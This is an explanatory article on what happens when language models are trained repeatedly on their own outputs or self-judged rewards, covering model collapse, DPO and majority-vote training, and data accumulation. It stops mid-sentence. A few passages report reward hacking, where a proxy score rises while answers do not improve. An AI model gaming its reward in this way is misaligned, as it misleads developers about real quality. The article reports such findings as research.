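# What happens when self-training and self-rewarding loops run for many iterations

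## Two kinds of loop and how their length is counted

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a token), given the text so far. Developers first train such a model on text that people wrote. Self-training means training a model further on its own outputs, or on those of an earlier version. Developers do this largely because expert-written examples are expensive. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliable correct answers also become hard to get at all once models match specialists in a field. Self-training becomes a loop when developers repeat it, using each model's output to train the next.

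A retraining loop is a chain in which each model learns to imitate text from earlier models in the chain. Suppose a publisher trains a small model on 10,000 children's stories by human authors. The model writes 10,000 new stories, the publisher trains a fresh model on those without anyone grading them, and the process repeats. If ten of the human stories had a shipwreck and the first model happens to write only six stories with one, the next model learns from six. Over many models, such losses can add up to model collapse, in which the original distribution of content disappears, starting with rare content.

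In a self-rewarding loop, the model's own judgement or confidence decides which of its outputs training reinforces. Suppose the prompt is to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The model writes four answers, and the same model then follows a grading instruction to score each one out of five. The developer uses the best-scored and worst-scored answers to adjust the model so that answers like the best one become more likely. After thousands of prompts, the developer starts again with the adjusted model, which now both writes and grades the answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) ran broadly this procedure for two rounds, after first training the model on human-written examples.

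Some loops score the model's answers without a written grade. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave a model maths problems without solutions, sampled 32 answers to each, and rewarded every answer that agreed with the most common one. Other methods reward the model for being confident.

### The parts of a loop

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides a self-improving system into data acquisition, data selection, model optimisation, refinement of answers at the time of use, and evaluation. Refining answers does not change the weights (the model's adjustable numbers), so it does not apply to loops that work by training. A slightly more detailed list of the other four parts fits the three examples above.

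| Part | Retrained on stories | Graded answers | Voted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | None, or a story opening | A separate, fixed model | Existing maths problems |
| Generator | The newest model | The newest model, 4 answers per prompt | The newest model, 32 answers per prompt |
| Judge or filter | None | The newest model, 0 to 5 points, average of 3 gradings | The most common final answer |
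| Data kept | All new stories | Best and worst answer as a pair, ties dropped | All answers with a readable result |
| Weight update | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
| Anchor | None, unless human stories stay in | Human-written examples at the start; the fixed prompt writer | The problems, but no answer key |

An anchor is an input that the loop cannot change, such as real data, a program that checks answers, or a frozen judge. The judge is whatever scores the outputs. Training pushes up this score, which is called a proxy reward because it stands in for actual quality. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked such signals from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's assessment of itself, the weakest. They found that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking.

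### Training methods and measures

Imitation in the table means supervised fine-tuning, which changes a model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over a set of examples, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In the common notation of *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), every token in the data gets a weight of 1, whatever its quality. A filter leaves the weight at 1 for outputs it keeps and sets it to 0 for outputs it drops. Reinforcement learning allows other weights, including negative ones. So in this notation a retraining loop and a self-rewarding loop differ mainly in the weight they give each output.

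Most methods with a reward also need a brake, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. If $Q$ gives two answers 50% each and $P$ gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.51, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, although practitioners call it one. In training, $P$ is usually the current model and $Q$ a frozen reference model, often the one that training started from. With this order, the penalty is large where the current model gives a lot of probability to text to which the reference model gave little (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

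The standard objective is then the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the brake. It has an exact best solution, in which the model's probability for each answer is the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns that solution around. If the best model follows from the reward, the reward can be read off the model, as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the reference probability, plus a constant that cancels when comparing two answers to one prompt. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss to minimise is

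$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start the model equals the reference, both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Yuan's group used, making the preferred answer ten times likelier and the rejected one ten times less likely brings it to about 0.49. Only the gap counts. Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both answers can fall, with the rejected one falling faster.

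Policy-gradient reinforcement learning works without pairs. The model samples answers, the judge gives each a reward $r(y)$, and the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad A(y)=r(y)-\bar r(x)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward for that prompt and $A$ is the advantage. Take 32 answers to a maths problem, of which 20 agree. Under majority voting those 20 get reward 1 and the other 12 get 0, the average is 0.625, and the advantages are +0.375 and −0.625. The update makes the popular answer more likely and the others less likely. Whether the popular answer is correct does not enter the calculation anywhere.

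Studies that follow a loop for long also report entropy, $H=-\sum p\log p$, which measures how spread out a model's probabilities are. Four equally likely next tokens give 2 bits, while 97% on one token and 1% on each of the other three gives about 0.24 bits. Some self-rewarding methods use low entropy as the reward, while other researchers only track it. When He and colleagues trained one model on majority votes and another on true answers, entropy fell faster in the model trained on votes.

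For tasks with a right answer, pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, usually averaged over many samples to reduce noise, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If each try at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@k. A model that solves every problem on half of its tries has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@16 of almost 100%, while a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. A loop that turned the first model into the second would cut pass@16 by about half without changing pass@1.

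### Generations, rounds and steps

Papers count the length of a loop in at least three units. A generation is one model in a retraining loop, starting from the model trained on real data. A round is one cycle of producing outputs, scoring them and training on the result. A step is one update of the weights. The word "iteration" can refer to any of them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO, has three nested counters in its pseudocode: an outer "iteration" that replaces the reference model, a "step" that samples new answers, and a "GRPO iteration" that updates the weights.

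The three iterations of Yuan and colleagues are one round of supervised fine-tuning on human-written data and two rounds of DPO on the model's own preferences. The DPO rounds used 3,964 and 6,942 pairs in batches of 16, or about 250 and 430 steps for each pass through the data. For Shafayat and colleagues, an iteration is a single step on 512 new answers to 16 problems. Each step is also a round, because every update uses a new vote among the model's answers, so a thousand iterations are a thousand steps and a thousand rounds. The two experiments are roughly similar in length when measured in steps, but the Shafayat experiment is hundreds of times longer when measured in rounds.

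The length of a single run can be counted in several ways. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with rewards from programs that check answers, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the run's length as 10,400 steps. The model produced 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps, so the run had 650 rounds. DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which divides the run into 26 stretches. The run made 1.6 passes through the training questions.

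Rounds can't be converted into steps because the two measure different things. The number of rounds is how often the judge saw new outputs, and so how often its preferences could compound. The number of steps is how often the weights moved, but how far they moved depends on the learning rate, the batch and the reward. Lambert writes that researchers often plot performance against the KL divergence from the original model instead of against training steps. This partly solves the problem by measuring how far the model has moved, though different training methods produce different amounts of divergence.

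The reference model can change during a long run. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses the previous round's model as the reference in each round, and R1-Zero replaces its reference model periodically. The reference then limits how far the model moves between replacements, but it puts no fixed limit on how far the model moves over the whole run. A small divergence in round three is therefore little evidence that the model will still be close to the original in round thirty.

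### Four courses of a long run

A self-training loop can keep improving over a long run. R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with a jump at step 8,200 when the developers doubled the permitted answer length. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reports large gains from prolonged training of a small model, ranging from 13.9% in coding to 54.8% in logic puzzles. That training used a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. Both runs depended on careful design, and R1-Zero's answer checkers tied its reward to correct answers. The last training stage of the final R1 model also used a learned judge of preferences. DeepSeek used that judge only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that using it for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the answers don't improve.

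The gains can also shrink towards zero without a fall in performance, which is called saturation. Yuan's group expected their method to saturate in realistic settings.

Slow drift is a gradual decline in performance or a gradual change in some property that the main score does not measure. Sudden collapse is a breakdown within a short stretch of training. In reinforcement learning, a fall in true performance is called policy collapse, and the proxy reward often keeps rising while it happens. In experiments by He and colleagues, training with majority voting or one confidence reward declined gradually, while training with other rewards failed outright. Even under their most stable settings, training collapsed at about 1,000 steps. The method alone does not determine the outcome. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting stayed stable on a model specialised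 in mathematics, but on a general model working on science questions, the reward spiked and performance then fell.

Early rounds are a poor guide to later ones. Four hypothetical runs could all start at 50% accuracy and reach 56%, 60% and 62% in their first three rounds. The first then gains a point every round and reaches 69% by round ten. The second rises to 63% and stays there. The third reaches 63% in round four, then loses half a point per round. The fourth stays at 63% until round eight, then falls to 20% by round ten. Accuracy through round three would not distinguish these runs, and neither would the proxy reward, since it can keep rising in all four.

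Something similar happened when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy under majority voting at first rose as fast as under true answers, but it peaked between 400 and 600 steps and then fell, while the run with true answers kept improving. On MATH, an easier set of problems, the two methods appeared to perform equally well until training continued for more than two passes through the data, when accuracy under majority voting collapsed.

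Short runs can also understate what longer training would achieve. The model in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) lost accuracy under a tight limit on answer length and took roughly 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. Under a looser limit, its accuracy on AIME 2024 then rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps. A plateau may come from the training schedule. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), accuracy seemed to plateau because the learning rate was shrinking towards zero, and accuracy began to rise again during 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate.

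According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), it was still unsettled under what conditions training without true answers works. Most published loops of this kind stop after three or four rounds or a few hundred steps. Which of the four courses is such a short run following?

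## How repeated sampling and refitting loses information

The simplest retraining loop has no judge and discards old data. A developer draws $n$ samples from an original distribution, fits a model to them, draws $n$ new samples from the model, fits the next model to those, and repeats. Nothing in this loop favours one kind of output over another, but it still loses information because a finite sample almost never matches its source exactly, and the next model learns only from that sample.

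*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) illustrates this loss with a die. Ten rolls of a fair die have about a 16% chance of including no 2. If that happens and someone reweights the die to match the rolls, it will never roll a 2. Later rounds can lose other numbers in the same way, but they can't bring the 2 back.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose the original data follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. The maximum-likelihood fit uses the sample mean $\bar x$ and the variance

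$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

On average this variance is slightly too small, since $\bar x$ comes from the same points and lies closer to them than $\mu$ does. The size of the error follows from an identity:

$$\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2=\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2+n(\bar x-\mu)^2.$$

The left side averages $n\sigma_0^2$. The last term averages $\sigma_0^2$, because the mean of $n$ points has variance $\sigma_0^2/n$. That leaves $(n-1)\sigma_0^2$ for the middle term, so the fitted variance averages $(1-1/n)\sigma_0^2$. The next generation loses the same fraction of what is left, and after $t$ generations

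$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\approx\sigma_0^2\,e^{-t/n}.$$

With $n=100$, 97% of the variance is left after 3 generations, 37% after 100 and under 1% after 500. A run of three generations is too short to reveal the loss, because the expected drop is only 3%, while a single estimate of variance from 100 points is typically off by about 14%.

Each refit also shifts the mean by a random error with variance $\sigma_t^2/n$, and over an endless run the expected squared shifts add up to exactly $\sigma_0^2$. Across many parallel runs, each chain would shrink to a point, but the points would be as spread out as the original data. Population geneticists call this process drift, and researchers also use it to model cultural change.

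### Why an unbiased estimator doesn't help

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at $\sigma_0^2$ at every iteration. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the chain's variance still goes to zero with probability 1.

Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a product of factors that average 1 usually shrinks. Suppose the factor is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. Multiplying one of each gives 0.75, and a long chain has about equal numbers of both. The average over all chains stays at 1 only because a few chains reach very large values. In the Gaussian loop with $n=100$ and the unbiased estimator, the median chain has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations and 0.6% after 500. The maximum-likelihood estimator is also biased downward, so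 its median chain has only about 13% left after 100 generations, compared with an average of 37%.

The distinction between average and typical chains also applies to a well-known theorem. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that with unbiased estimators the variance goes to zero while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), however, the distance in a single chain almost surely converges to a finite value.

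*Context Collapse* also shows that the variance goes to zero if and only if the sample size grows linearly with the generation number or more slowly. Each generation loses about $1/n$ of the variance, where $n$ is the sample size, so the total loss depends on whether the sum of the $1/n$ terms is finite. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the loop loses only about 2% of the variance in total, in expectation. If it grows by 100 each generation, the variance goes to zero in the limit, but about 93% is left after 1,000 generations. The limit can therefore have little bearing on any run that someone could carry out. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) found that mixing in a fixed share of real data also prevents collapse in this setting, and that the size of the share affects only the rate.

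### Words and other discrete items

The loss is easier to see in discrete data such as text. An item with probability 0.001 is missing from a sample of 1,000 with probability $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. If the item is missing, a model that copies the sample's frequencies gives it probability zero, and no later generation can produce it.

An item that survives with a few copies stays at risk. Each copy leads to one copy in the next sample on average, sometimes to several and often to none. Suresh's group used this to work out the rate. If a rare item has $\lambda$ copies in the original data, the probability that it has disappeared after $k$ generations is about

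$$e^{-\lambda g_k},\qquad g_1=1,\quad g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k},$$

where $g_k$ is the chance that a single copy in the first generated sample still has descendants in the $k$-th. It always lies between $1/k$ and $3/k$. The formula gives these values:

| Copies in the original data | Gone after 3 generations | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 1% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 14% |

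The six shipwreck stories left in the earlier example would have a 6% chance of disappearing within three more generations and a 36% chance within ten. These chances depend on the number of copies and hardly at all on the total size of the collection. A larger collection protects a given word by including it more often, but natural text always has many words that occur only once or twice, so some are always at risk of being lost in the first few generations.

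Overall diversity shrinks at the same rate as the Gaussian variance. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple model of next-word prediction. If each generation is trained on $n$ samples from the previous one, the expected chance that two random draws differ is multiplied by $(1-1/n)$ per generation. If that chance starts at 90% and $n$ is 1,000, it is about 33% after 1,000 generations. Eventually only one word is left. Each word's probability of being the last one left equals its original probability, so a word that the original data used 70% of the time takes over in about 70% of chains, and a word used 1% of the time takes over in about 1%.

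Seddik and colleagues proved that the expected time until one item is left is at least of order $n$ and at most of order $n^2$, and their simulations came out close to $n$. The whole process therefore takes about $n$ generations, for discrete items as well as for Gaussians. The two groups agree on the mathematics but describe the speed differently, depending on the size of $n$. Seddik and colleagues call total collapse relatively fast because its probability approaches 1 exponentially, while Suresh and colleagues expect forgetting to take a very long time because real datasets are huge.

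The language model in the Seddik paper learns a separate distribution for the next word after each context, so $n$ is the number of times that context occurs, not the number of words in the corpus. A particular phrase may occur only twenty times in a corpus of a billion words. In this model, the variety of words that can follow it would then disappear within some tens of generations, long before the overall word frequencies had visibly changed. Suresh and colleagues tested their own bounds using n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, with a million tokens of new text per generation. The bounds closely matched the number of distinct tokens that survived, even for longer contexts.

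Druck and Smith studied a loop with a very small $n$ and no retraining. A chatbot answered a question using about ten web documents, and the researchers turned its answers into articles. In the next round, these articles replaced some or all of the documents or competed with them in a search. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. After five rounds of a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, every name appeared in all ten answers or in none. Small samples don't fully explain this, because the models also cited their own articles more often than other sources of similar quality.

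### Early and late collapse

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In the early stage, the model begins to lose the rare content in the tails of the distribution. In the late stage, it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variance.

The formulas show that rare items can disappear long before overall diversity falls noticeably. In a loop with a million samples per generation, 63% of the items that occurred once are gone after three generations, while the chance that two random draws differ has fallen by only 0.0003% of its value. A test of average performance would not reveal this loss, so researchers can detect it in a short run only by checking rare items directly.

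Shumailov's group describes three sources of error. One is finite sampling, which disappears as the sample grows. Another is limited expressiveness, where the model can't represent the true distribution. A single Gaussian fitted to data with two peaks loses the two peaks in the first generation, however much data there is. If this were the only error, the damage would stop there, since the next Gaussian could match its predecessor perfectly. The third is imperfect training, such as a bias in the optimisation method or a badly chosen objective. More data or a more flexible model does not remove it, and it can recur in every generation. The three also interact, because a more expressive model may follow either the true distribution or the noise in its sample more closely.

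The two toy models above include only sampling error, so their time scale of $n$ generations can't be used to estimate the time scale of loops in which the other errors dominate.

### The 2024 language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on a language model, and their result made model collapse widely known. They first fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For every block of 64 tokens in the training set, the model then generated the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original, which they used to train the next model. They ran the loop from generation 0 to generation 9 and repeated it five times.

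The measure was perplexity on real test articles, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m started at 115 and reached 34 after fine-tuning on real data. When later generations trained only on generated text, for five passes each, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training set included a random 10% of the real data, with ten passes, perplexity rose only slightly.

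The text became visibly worse. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the generation 0 model continued with muddled but relevant sentences about architecture, while the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, as the toy models predict, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. The discrete toy model cannot show these new errors because items can disappear from it but new ones cannot appear.

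The timing doesn't fit the toy model either. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) digitised the published curves and reports that perplexity rose sharply within one generation, then levelled off. Sampling error from a dataset of this size would build up slowly over a great many generations. The difference is probably due to the group's use of beam search to generate text, which kept the five most promising continuations at each point and returned the best one. Beam search involves no random sampling, so the experiment mainly measured what happens when a model learns from its own most likely outputs.

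Shumailov's group noted that the experiments covered only a few generations, whereas the theory mostly concerns what happens as the number of generations approaches infinity. The theory also assumes that each model learns only from the newest model's data. The original article misprinted this condition, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it.

### How low-temperature sampling speeds up the loss

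Developers often sample text at a temperature $T$ below 1, which makes likely tokens even likelier. The sampler raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales:

$$p_i\;\to\;\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}.$$

If the next model learns the sharpened distribution and the developer samples from it at the same temperature, the sharpening compounds. With two options and unlimited data, sampling at $T=0.7$ raises the probability of the likelier option from 60% to about 77% after three generations, 92% after five, and practically 100% after ten. For a Gaussian, sampling at temperature $T$ multiplies the variance by $T$, so less than 3% of the original variance is left after ten generations at 0.7, regardless of $n$. The time scale of $n$ generations applies only when the sampler draws from the model's actual distribution.

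Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, tested the effect of sampling temperature on an LSTM, an older type of language model, trained on three novels. Validation loss rose about 90 times faster per generation at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1, even though the loop kept all its old data. They also repeatedly retrained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on text sampled at 0.8, and its perplexity on real articles reached roughly 1,960 by generation 15. Adding a training term on text that the model wrote at a higher temperature halved that perplexity. They didn't run GPT-2 at temperature 1 for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the lower temperature.

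Temperature made less difference in other set-ups. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) ran chains of ten generations on OPT-125m, with beam search as the baseline. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 gave almost the same results. At a temperature of 1, a single-model chain had higher perplexity than the baseline early on and lower perplexity later, for a marginal gain overall. This is weak evidence against the sharpening account, because beam search is already an extreme case of favouring likely text.

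### Where the toy model misleads about large models

Large models can fail much sooner than sampling error alone would predict. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four code-writing models for five rounds, with 5,000 generated samples and 3,000 training steps per round. With $n=5{,}000$, the toy formula predicts a loss of 0.1% over five generations. Without any filter, the share of HumanEval programming problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved fell from 45.1% to 4.9%. Code Llama-7B's share fell less, from 32.8% to 17.7%. By the last round, only a third of the code that Qwen2.5-Coder trained on ran successfully. Each model learned to imitate its predecessor's mistakes, which the toy model doesn't account for.

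Sampling software can also break the assumption that samples are independent. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, retrained eight language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own continuations of Wikipedia text. With one popular program for running models, a fixed random seed gives every prompt in a batch the same random draws, and reusing the seed repeats those draws in the next generation. Training makes the phrases that these draws favoured more likely, and the repeated draws then favour them again. In one model, the fraction of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When every prompt had its own seed, the fraction stayed above 0.99.

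Some of the fast repetition in earlier experiments may therefore come from the sampler. Liu and Han found the same seed handling in a published study of model collapse, where three quarters of the released rows for one iteration were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. They don't claim this explains the study's results. At a temperature of 0.7, however, the models with repeated seeds behaved like those with independent seeds for six generations.

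With the seed problem removed, five of the eight models drifted slowly. Their perplexity, measured by a separate model, rose by between 33% and about 100% over three generations. The other three became incoherent. One produced word salad in generation 2, and by generation 3, 93% of its samples contained long runs of symbols. Its score for unique word sequences stayed near 1 throughout because each nonsensical output was different. Liu and Han did not establish whether the incoherence came from the models, the prompts or the training recipe, so the time to failure can't yet be predicted, even for models of similar size under the same procedure.

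Variance can be just as poor a guide. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, a study of image generators, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that variance becomes negligible only after an extremely large number of iterations, whereas image quality and diversity decline quickly. The average distance between each generated image and its nearest neighbour in the training set fell almost exponentially, until the models were just copying their training images. Larger datasets slowed the decline, and with only 1,024 images the model was copying from the first iteration. The generated images had gathered into many small clusters, which together covered roughly the same area as before. A single Gaussian can't represent this, because it can lose diversity only by becoming narrower.

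Hodel and West compared OPT models with 125 million and 350 million parameters in single-model chains. The larger one started with lower perplexity but deteriorated more in later generations. By contrast, the toy model suggests that a larger model would be no worse off, because only $n$ appears in its formulas. Hodel and West propose that once the generated data are worse than what the model already knows, a model that learns more from the data also deteriorates more.

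In other respects the toy model is too pessimistic. A neural language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so a word missing from one sample can return in the next. It also generalises between contexts and can fill a gap in one from what it learned in another. The experiments also rarely remove every influence of real text. Shumailov and colleagues started each training cycle from a pre-trained model and took their prompts from real articles. Liu and Han did the same with their prompts, and in most runs they trained a fresh copy of the original weights each time. In the one model where they tested continuing from the previous generation's weights instead, diversity and perplexity matched the restarted chain at generation 3 and stayed level through generation 5. Restarting was therefore not what kept the drift slow in that model, but every generation still used real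 prompts.

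## What changes when old data are kept

A developer who runs a retraining loop must decide what to do with old data. In the earlier example, the publisher starts with 10,000 human stories and every model writes 10,000 more. Under the replace rule, each new model trains only on the newest 10,000 stories. Under the accumulate rule, it trains on everything so far, which is 20,000 stories for the second model and a million for the hundredth. Under the subsample rule, the publisher keeps everything but trains each model on 10,000 stories drawn at random. Human stories make up 1% of the hundredth model's data under both accumulate and subsample, but accumulate includes all 10,000 of them and subsample only about 100.

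Keeping old data also preserves rare content. Under replacement, a shipwreck that occurs in only one human story will probably be gone within three generations. If the publisher keeps everything, the original story stays in the pool, so a later random draw can include it even if an earlier one missed it.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, argue that subsampling comes closest to practice. They point to the Llama, GPT and Phi models, whose developers had limited computing power, reused some older datasets and added new web text. Other papers use different names for the rules. For example, *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) uses "full synthetic data cycle" for replacement.

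### Test error in linear regression

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacement and accumulation in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. Each data point has $d$ input numbers $x$ and a label $y=x\cdot w^*+\varepsilon$, where $w^*$ is the true set of weights and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from $T$ such points. It then relabels the same inputs using its estimated weights, adding noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from the new labels.

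The test error $E_n$ of the $n$-th fit is the expected squared distance between its weights and $w^*$, for independent inputs with variance 1. The first fit, on real data, has the error

$$E_1=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

For the later fits, the two rules give

$$E_n^{\text{replace}}=n\,E_1,\qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}}=E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1.$$

The difference comes from how much weight the newest batch gets. A batch with labels from model $\hat w_n$ would, on its own, lead to the estimate $\hat w_n+e_{n+1}$, where $e_{n+1}$ is a fresh random error of the same size as the first fit's. Under replacement this is the next model, so the errors pile up at full size. Under accumulation, the next model is the average over all $n+1$ batches. The $n$ older batches average to $\hat w_n$, so

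$$\hat w_{n+1}=\frac{n\,\hat w_n+(\hat w_n+e_{n+1})}{n+1}=\hat w_n+\frac{e_{n+1}}{n+1}.$$

The squared error therefore rises by only $E_1/(n+1)^2$, and the sum of these terms is finite.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a loop that discards old data but generates as much new data as an accumulating loop would hold. Its error grows logarithmically with $n$. For subsampling, a similar calculation gives a limit of $\pi^2/2-2$, or about 2.93, if $T$ is much larger than $d$. The table shows the error as a multiple of $E_1$.

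| Fits | Replace | Replace, growing batches | Subsample | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 2.08 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 2.65 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 2.91 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 2.93 | 1.64 |

After three fits, the error under replacement is 2.2 times the error under accumulation, and after 100 fits it is 61 times as large. A three-fit experiment would therefore suggest only a difference of degree, because after three fits the error under accumulation has already gone through more than half of its total increase, while most of the increase under replacement is still to come. After 100 fits, a fixed-size sample that includes old data also does better than a hundred times as much data from the newest model alone.

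According to Vu and colleagues, Dey and Donoho's *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway* (2024) extends the bound from linear regression to generalised linear models whose estimates are approximately normal in large samples.

### Language models, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then ran both rules on small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. The original data were TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, so they are "real" only in the sense that they came first. Each generation was a newly initialised model trained for one pass through its data. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories, in nats per token.

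| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace | Tenth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | Not run |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not run |

A rise in loss from 1.82 to 2.91 raises perplexity from about 6 to 18. When the models were trained on growing batches of purely synthetic text, the fourth GPT-2 had a loss of 2.18. This was between the losses for accumulation and replacement, as in the regression.

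Accumulation probably lowered the loss because a single pass through four times as much data also means four times as many training steps. On a fifth of the dataset, accumulation lowered the loss by 0.28 when the models made one pass and by 0.12 when they made three, which fits this explanation. The tabulated losses for accumulation also stop at the fourth model, when a quarter of the data was still original.

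Under accumulation, test loss can rise very little even when a model's output gets much worse. Suppose a share $s$ of the training stories is original and a model fits the whole mixture perfectly. It then gives every original story at least $s$ times the probability that a perfect model of the original stories would, so its loss is at most $\ln(1/s)$ higher per story. After 100 generations, when 1% of the training stories are original, this limit is 4.6 nats per story, or about 0.02 per token for a story of 200 tokens. The limit holds even if the other 99% are nonsense, in which case most of the model's own stories would be nonsense too.

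The team's experiment with image generators shows a gap of this kind. They trained variational autoencoders, which compress images and rebuild them, on photographs of celebrities. Under replacement, all generated faces eventually looked alike. Under accumulation, the test error still rose, though much more slowly. Details such as glasses also became rarer in new faces, although the model could still reproduce them when it rebuilt a real photograph.

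The third experiment used a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, initially trained on 40,000 examples. Over eight generations, the loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, it jumped in the first generation trained on synthetic data and then changed little, which doesn't match the steady growth in the regression.

### Kazdan's tests of a fixed-size draw

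Under accumulation, each model takes more compute to train than the last. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore added the subsample rule in *Collapse or Thrive?* and compared all three rules in five settings: Gaussians, density estimates, linear regression, pretraining on TinyStories and fine-tuning of language models. The three statistical settings ran for 100 generations. In all five settings, the loss under subsampling was higher than under accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it typically levelled off.

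The fine-tuning experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and about 12,500 instruction-following examples. Over ten rounds, the loss on real data rose when new data replaced the old, but accumulating the data avoided this collapse. These models are much larger than the ones in the TinyStories experiment, although ten rounds is few compared with the regression.

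For a one-dimensional Gaussian, Kazdan's group also found the exact long-run result. With $n$ samples per generation, the expected variance under accumulation is

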